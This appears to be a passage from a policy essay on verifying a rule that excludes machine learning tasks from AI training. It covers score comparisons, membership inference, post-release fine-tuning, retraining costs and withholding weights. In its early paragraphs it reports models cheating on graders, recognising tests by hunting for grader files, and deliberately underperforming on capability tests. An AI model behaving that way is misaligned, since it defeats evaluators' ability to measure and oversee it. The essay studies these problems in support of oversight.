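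The same problem could reverse the result of a before-and-after test. Suppose the later checkpoint cheated in six of its successful attempts at the 75 machine learning tasks and never cheated on the controls. Counting those six as failures lowers *M*₁ from 48% to 40% and changes the excess gain from 6 points to −2. This is reasonable for measuring honest skill, but a model able to break a grader might also have been able to solve the task. The assessor should read the rollouts and publish the excess gain under each scoring rule. METR also believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so both checkpoints should get the same wording.

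Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and training may make them better at it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a recognition rate of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the experimental models searched for files such as "grader.py" and reasoned about the grader's criteria. These are different models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training. But if the later checkpoint recognises tests more often, it may approach the same task differently from the earlier one, which would account for part of the difference in their scores.

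Developers can't yet reliably measure how often models recognise tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. People can also instruct a model to underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, and a model may deliberately do so without being told. A low machine learning score therefore doesn't prove that a developer left machine learning tasks out of training.

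An assessor can reduce these problems by making the tests resemble ordinary work and reading the model's reasoning. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping that reasoning readable to humans, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to the model's internals as well as its answers. The control tasks should also look as much like an evaluation as the machine learning tasks do. Otherwise the model might recognise only one set as a test, and the subtraction would no longer cancel the effect.

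### Looking for particular tasks in the weights

Another kind of test, called membership inference, checks whether a model was trained on one particular item. The memorisation test for training transcripts is an early related method. Researchers usually report the accuracy of membership inference as an AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen training item a higher score than a randomly chosen item that wasn't in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

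Most of these methods look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that such methods work poorly after reinforcement learning because it gives the model no fixed text to reproduce. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, found that reinforcement learning could change a model's behaviour on training problems without a matching rise in the signals that the older methods use.

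Tao and colleagues developed a method based on behaviour instead. They ask the model to solve a problem, then to solve it again in a different way, and measure how uncertain it is about each next word in both answers. If the pattern of uncertainty hardly changes between the two, the model may have settled on one approach during training. On mathematics and logic problems, the method improved AUC by up to 30% over older methods, which performed close to chance.

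*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two checkpoints as a before-and-after test. Its method, DIBA, has each checkpoint attempt a problem eight times. It records how often each succeeds and how far the later checkpoint's word probabilities have moved from the earlier one's. A simple classifier combines these measurements into a score, after being trained on problems that the researchers know were or were not used in training.

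On mathematics problems, DIBA's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84. At a threshold where only 0.1% of unused problems caused a false alarm, it identified 7 to 15% of the training problems. On tasks that involve calling software tools, its AUC was about 0.70, and it identified about 23% of the training tasks at the same false alarm rate. Those tasks are closer to agentic work than mathematics is, but they tested whether the model called functions correctly, not whether it could finish a long project.

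DIBA worked best on problems where there was room for visible improvement, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.94. On problems that both checkpoints always solved, it was close to guessing. The first result is encouraging for an exclusion rule, because developers prefer tasks that the model solves only occasionally at first. But most of the false alarms were easy problems on which the model had improved by training on other problems. Transfer can therefore cause errors in this test as well as in the comparison of scores. Accuracy also fell when the classifier had been trained on models that used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the tested model, so an assessor would need to know which algorithm the developer used.

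An assessor might have 10,000 known machine learning tasks, 20 of which the developer secretly trained on. At DIBA's error rates for mathematics, the test would flag between one and three of those 20, along with about ten of the other tasks. Most flagged tasks would therefore be ones the developer had not trained on.

Larger training runs may be harder to test. In DIBA's main experiments, training repeated the same problems for up to 60 passes. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, built a more realistic test by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2.15 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. They held back some items of each type so that used and unused items came from the same source. The best of 12 methods averaged an AUC of only 0.529, and no method exceeded 0.503 on coding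 problems from the reinforcement learning stage. The 12 included the method by Tao and colleagues but not DIBA, so the experiment doesn't show how well DIBA would do at that scale. A developer that repeats a few forbidden tasks many times might leave stronger traces than this test suggests, but someone would have to measure that.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a badly chosen comparison can produce convincing evidence of training that never happened. A standard method separated general questions from coding problems with an AUC of 0.908 because the subjects differed, although the model had trained on neither set. An assessor who compared machine learning tasks with ordinary software repairs could make the same mistake. The unused examples therefore have to be machine learning tasks of the same kind that the assessor knows the developer never had. *LaRA* (2026), which looks for traces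 of training in a model's internal activity, compares 30 training problems per model with 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, so differences between the sources could affect its results too.

Gradient methods examine the weights more directly. A gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make the model better at a given example. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents GradAudit, a method based on the idea that examples used in training produce stable gradients that point in similar directions, while those of unused examples are more scattered. GradAudit averages the gradients of some confirmed training examples and measures how closely a new example's gradient matches the average. It ignores the parts of the weights that don't help to separate known training examples from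 unused ones.

In seven experiments on models that handle both images and text, GradAudit's AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It caught 13.5 to 66.8% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 5% of the unused ones. That false alarm rate is 50 times the one used for DIBA. The experiments covered pretraining and fine-tuning, which provide fixed text for calculating a gradient. Zhu and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, where the gradient depends on the model's own attempts and their scores. The assessor would also need the model's weights and some confirmed training examples, which a developer that denies using any machine learning tasks would not supply.

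Researchers have therefore shown that reinforcement learning tasks can leave detectable traces in small models, but not that anyone can reliably find traces of long machine learning tasks in a frontier model. All these methods also require the assessor to have the task already, so they can't reveal one that the developer built in-house and never shared. They would be more useful when an inspector finds a machine learning environment on the developer's servers and the developer says it was only for testing. A strong trace of its tasks in the weights would justify searching the run logs for that environment first.

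### Using a result to decide where to inspect

Before the test, the assessor should decide what excess gain would trigger an inspection. Zero is a poor threshold because transfer can produce a positive excess gain even when the developer follows the rule. It would be better to base the threshold on runs whose training mix an inspector has already examined and found compliant. If those runs produced excess gains of up to 5 points, a result of 15 would stand out much more than a result of 6. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses similar safeguards for a different measurement, including comparisons with no true effect and others with a known effect. An assessor could do the same using small models, some trained on machine learning tasks and some not.

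Even with a good threshold, a regulator who treated a flagged run as proof of a violation would falsely accuse some developers. Suppose that 10 of 100 training runs break the rule, and that the test flags 80% of those and 10% of the compliant runs. It would flag eight runs that broke the rule and nine that didn't. A flagged run would have a 47% chance of being a violation, compared with 10% before the test. A flag would therefore justify reading the run's rollouts, but would not by itself justify a fine.

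An assessor should not cancel a planned inspection because a result falls below the threshold. With 75 tasks and one attempt each, a measured excess gain of zero would still be compatible with a true excess of about 22 points, or about 15 if the assessor pairs the tasks. Training on the forbidden tasks might also have improved a skill that the test didn't cover, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

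If the developer saved checkpoints throughout the run, the assessor can also use the test to find the most suspicious part. The assessor would compare nearby checkpoints, as in Apollo Research's proposal for studying scheming, and look for a sudden rise in the machine learning score without a similar rise in the control score. Ten checkpoints give nine intervals to compare, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a compliant run has about a 37% chance of at least one. The assessor should therefore repeat the test on fresh tasks before asking the developer for the rollouts from a suspicious interval.

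## Fine-tuning by others after release

Even if a developer follows the exclusion rule and passes every check of its training run, its model may become good at machine learning a few weeks after release if someone else trains it further on the excluded tasks. The rule and the checks apply only to the developer's own training.

### Three ways the skill can return

If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can download the model and use reinforcement learning to train it on machine learning tasks. The developer takes no part in this training and has no record of it.

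A developer that keeps its model's weights closed may still sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, or tasks with graders, and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. The customer can use the copy but doesn't receive its weights.

A user can also get better results without changing any weights, by writing clearer instructions, adding worked examples or using a better agent program. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a better agent program sometimes mattered as much as training.

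| Route | Who holds the records | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on open weights | Whoever retrains the model, and perhaps a cloud company that rented them chips | The new model's skill and weights, if its owner publishes it |
| A fine-tuning service | The company that runs the service | The uploaded tasks and graders, the rollouts and the size of each job |
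| Tools and instructions | The user, and the company that runs the model if the weights are closed | The instructions and the agent program, since no training took place |

If a developer publishes a hash of the weights it releases, an outsider who finds a retrained copy can use it to confirm that the weights have changed. The outsider then knows that someone altered the model after release and can avoid blaming the wrong party. The hash doesn't show which tasks that person used.

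Using tools is cheap and leaves no trained model behind. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gave each agent one H20 chip and 24 hours per task, and reports average costs of about $5 to $55 per task. *ScienceFlow*'s system won gold on 22 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks in at least one run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared agent programs on 30 MLE-bench tasks and found that results improved quickly in the first few hours, then levelled off after five to ten. A user has to pay for those hours again with every new task, whereas retraining is paid for once and can improve all later work.

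### How long an omission lasts

The best evidence on whether an omission survives later fine-tuning comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, 8 to 9% of the total, from the training data. To simulate an attack, they then trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects.

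The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of this training. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

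However, running 10,000 steps costs very little. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the biology collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove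 knowledge after pretraining. But larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the computing spent on pretraining them.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) supplemented filtering with active suppression by taking one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text after every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered one. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens. One that also had suppression needed 2.09 million, which is 20 times as many but only 0.01% of the tokens used in its pretraining.

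These numbers are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. A model might learn the vocabulary and style of those papers long before it learned the facts in them.

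### Why machine learning would probably return sooner

The biology models never read the material they lacked, but an exclusion rule does not change pretraining, so a model trained under one would still have read machine learning papers, textbooks and code. It would lack only practice at machine learning tasks. Rathi and Radford write that once a capability exists in a base model (one that has had only pretraining), it is "extremely hard to remove", because later training mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. If that applies here, someone who fine-tunes the model would have much less to teach it than an attacker who starts from one of the biology models.

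O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Machine learning engineering fits neither description well. It requires some specialised knowledge, but much of the work is reading error messages, fixing scripts and keeping track of files, and a developer under the rule would still teach all of that through permitted tasks.

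Training data for machine learning is also much easier to find than training data for biological weapons. Few people can write good training material on biological weapons, and those who can have reason to keep it secret. Machine learning tasks are public, and many come with a dataset and a way to score the answer. *MLE-Dojo* contains more than 200 such tasks, mostly from Kaggle. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a system that turns old Kaggle competitions into training tasks. One agent selects suitable competitions, automatic checks find faults for the system to repair, and people review the results before training starts.

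A developer could go beyond the rule and filter machine learning text out of pretraining, or suppress the subject as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine. Either would probably also damage programming, the closest subject to machine learning, which developers and their customers would be very reluctant to lose. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression damaged performance on medicine by far the most, but it also damaged performance on biology questions more than on general ones.

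### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

How much fine-tuning adds may depend on how well the developer has already trained the model in general skills. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which were probably better than those most attackers would have.

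Stopping the model from refusing harmful requests was easy. Its biology scores then rose substantially, partly because it now answered the questions and partly because it had improved. It still scored below o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests.

Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks it never succeeded without hints. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too early, rather than from weak hacking skills. The researchers weren't surprised, because the model had already had extensive training in general agentic skills.

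If machine learning is similar, outsiders who retrain a well-trained model will gain little, but the exclusion rule won't have held back much skill either. If training on machine learning tasks adds a lot of skill, outsiders will have more to restore. The cyber result can't show which is true, because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on a broad range of material and does not say that it left out hacking. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which is to train a model without machine learning tasks and measure how quickly fine-tuning restores the skill.

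The third category in OpenAI's risk framework, AI self-improvement, is the closest to an exclusion rule. Wallace and colleagues did not test it, because they judged that gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold and that a little extra training was unlikely to change that much. Their judgment may have been right for this model, but outsiders have since made small models noticeably better at machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* did this with a 3-billion-parameter model. Tian and Yang trained a 4-billion-parameter model to shorten the training of a small language model. In one case, the model rewrote part of the training program to run faster on a graphics chip. Such results are still far from automated AI research, but a developer releasing a stronger model today would have less excuse for skipping the test.

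### What retraining would cost

*AceGRPO* gives an idea of the size of a training run by outsiders. It trained for 400 steps on 134 public competition tasks from *MLE-Dojo*, with eight attempts at each of eight tasks per step. That makes 25,600 attempts, or about 190 per task.

The table shows the estimated cost of a run with the same number of tasks and of two larger runs. The estimates use Barber and Denain's figures of $200 to $2,000 to build each task and about $2,400 of computing to train on it. They also include $100 to $6,400 per task for the experiments the agent runs, the range calculated above for light and heavy use of accelerators.

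| Training tasks | Building the tasks | Computing for training | The agent's experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 public tasks | $0 | $0.3 million | Up to $0.9 million | $0.3 to $1.2 million |
| 1,000 new tasks | $0.2 to $2 million | $2.4 million | $0.1 to $6.4 million | $2.7 to $10.8 million |
| 5,000 new tasks | $1 to $10 million | $12 million | $0.5 to $32 million | $13.5 to $54 million |

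These rough estimates leave out salaries and failed runs, and a very large model would cost more per rollout. But better methods can reduce the number of experiments, and many competition tasks need little hardware. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) tested agents on 22 competitions with a single consumer graphics card and 12 hours per task.

The attacker that OpenAI imagined could afford the smallest run and possibly the middle one. A well-funded start-up could pay for any of them. Expertise may be harder to get than money, because large reinforcement learning systems are difficult to build. But anyone who starts from open weights avoids the cost of pretraining.

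The retrained model would probably start somewhat behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capabilities index. The gap was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

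How far open models lag behind depends on what the tests measure. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects points out that such comparisons often use a very simple agent program instead of the ones in which the models were trained. None of these figures measures skill at AI research specifically.

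Suppose a developer finishes a closed model in January without training it on any machine learning tasks. If open models lag by four months, one of similar general ability appears in May. If outsiders need two months to retrain it, they have the missing skill by July, or by November if the lag is actually eight months. If the rule doesn't cover the open model's developer, that developer may have included machine learning tasks from the start, and outsiders wouldn't need the two months of retraining.

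### Extending the rule to whoever fine-tunes

A regulator could apply the exclusion rule to anyone who fine-tunes a model with more than a set amount of computing. This would be fair to the original developer and would cover the companies with the most resources. However, the threshold is hard to set. A threshold of $10 million would miss the smallest run in the table and nearly all versions of the middle one. A threshold of $100,000 would cover all three, but also many universities and ordinary businesses, which would then have to keep rollouts and admit inspectors.

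A determined group could also divide its training into ten small runs, each starting from the previous run's weights. The regulator would have to count all the training since the original download, including any done by other people whose modified weights the group had used. Accounting for chips wouldn't help much, since even a $10 million run would be hard to find in the accounts of a large cloud company. Groups in countries without the rule would be free to train on machine learning tasks and publish the result.

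A threshold might still deter legitimate companies that want to sell a retrained model, because they have a reputation to protect and their product would attract attention. It would have little effect on people who retrain a model for their own use.

### Screening fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services are easier to supervise because one company sees the whole job. The company could apply the same definition of a machine learning task that it must follow in its own training, scan uploaded tasks and graders with a classifier, and have people review unclear cases. An inspector could then sample accepted jobs and test the classifier with disguised machine learning tasks.

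Customers would object to anyone reading their data, which may include trade secrets or patient records. They could also disguise the purpose of a job more easily than a developer could, because the company providing the fine-tuning knows little about them. An RNA task like the one in the table of example entries might come from a drug company with no interest in AI research, and refusing the task would deny the drug company help it has good reason to want. The screening would have to cover supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, as the rule itself does.

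The rule should also treat the developer's own use of the service as part of its training. Otherwise the developer could finish a compliant model, have a subsidiary order fine-tuning on machine learning tasks, and use the resulting copy for research. An inspector could find this in the service's records if they could see who the customers were.

### Testing a retrained copy before release

Before releasing open weights, which can't be recalled, a developer can try to learn what others could do with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release, since a developer is in effect releasing every version that others could make from its weights. People can also make such versions by merging several models or training one to imitate another.

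OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how such a test can inform a decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own methods. A similar test for machine learning would train a copy of the finished model on a large set of public tasks with a fixed budget and measure its skill before and after. An embedded evaluator could choose the tasks and confirm that the developer had made a serious effort.

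The test would need an exemption from the exclusion rule, because it deliberately creates the model the rule is meant to prevent. The developer would have to keep this copy away from its researchers and delete it afterwards, and an inspector would have to check that it had done both.

A reassuring result would also go out of date. Other people may have better tasks or larger budgets, training methods improve, and the developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each release is judged by how little it adds to existing open models, a series of releases that each look harmless can gradually reach a dangerous level. A regulator would therefore need an absolute limit on skill after fine-tuning, which is closer to a capability limit than to a rule about training tasks.

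### Withholding the weights

If the developer never publishes the model's weights, outsiders can retrain the model only by stealing the weights or by using a fine-tuning service the developer sells. Keeping the weights private is the most reliable way to preserve the omission of machine learning tasks, and it also lets the developer monitor how people use the model. It doesn't affect other companies' open models, and users can still improve the closed model's results with tools.

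It would also sacrifice large benefits. O'Brien and colleagues, who set out to make open models safer, credit them with greater transparency, more open research and less concentration of power. Most universities and small companies couldn't afford to train such models, but with open weights they can study a model's internals and adapt it to their needs without a large company's permission.

Research on exclusion rules relies heavily on open models. Most experiments on what skill machine learning tasks add started from the open Qwen models, and Choi and colleagues tested their checks of training records partly on published checkpoints. Without open weights, the public would know much less about whether such a rule works and would have to rely on the companies subject to it to find out. A regulator should therefore have evidence that machine learning tasks add a lot of skill before it asks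 developers to withhold weights for this reason.

### If only the largest developers can use the skill

Defenders of the rule can reply that it doesn't have to keep the skill from everyone. A model that is good at AI research speeds up frontier progress only if its owner can afford to test its ideas at scale and train the next model. A start-up with a retrained open model has a useful research assistant but not the computing power of a company like OpenAI.

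That is a good answer for the start-up, but a large developer could use the start-up's model. The developer could keep all machine learning tasks out of its own training, but download an open model that others had trained on such tasks and use it to run experiments on its own chips. It would have obeyed the rule, and its research assistant would be only somewhat worse than one it could have trained itself, perhaps six to ten months behind, as in the example above.

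A regulator could close this gap by restricting which models a developer may use for capabilities research. But to check compliance, inspectors would then need the same usage logs as for Amodei's waiting period, in addition to the training records.

Discoveries also spread. If a university group used a retrained model to find a cheaper way to train language models and published it, the largest developers could adopt the method without using the model. They would still have to wait for the discovery, and would have less control over the direction of the research than if their own systems were doing it.

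The reply therefore supports the rule as a way to delay the largest developers. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind. Six to ten months could matter a great deal if the next generation of models would otherwise take over most AI research. The delay would be much shorter if one of those developers published the weights of its best model, because others could start restoring the skill that day.
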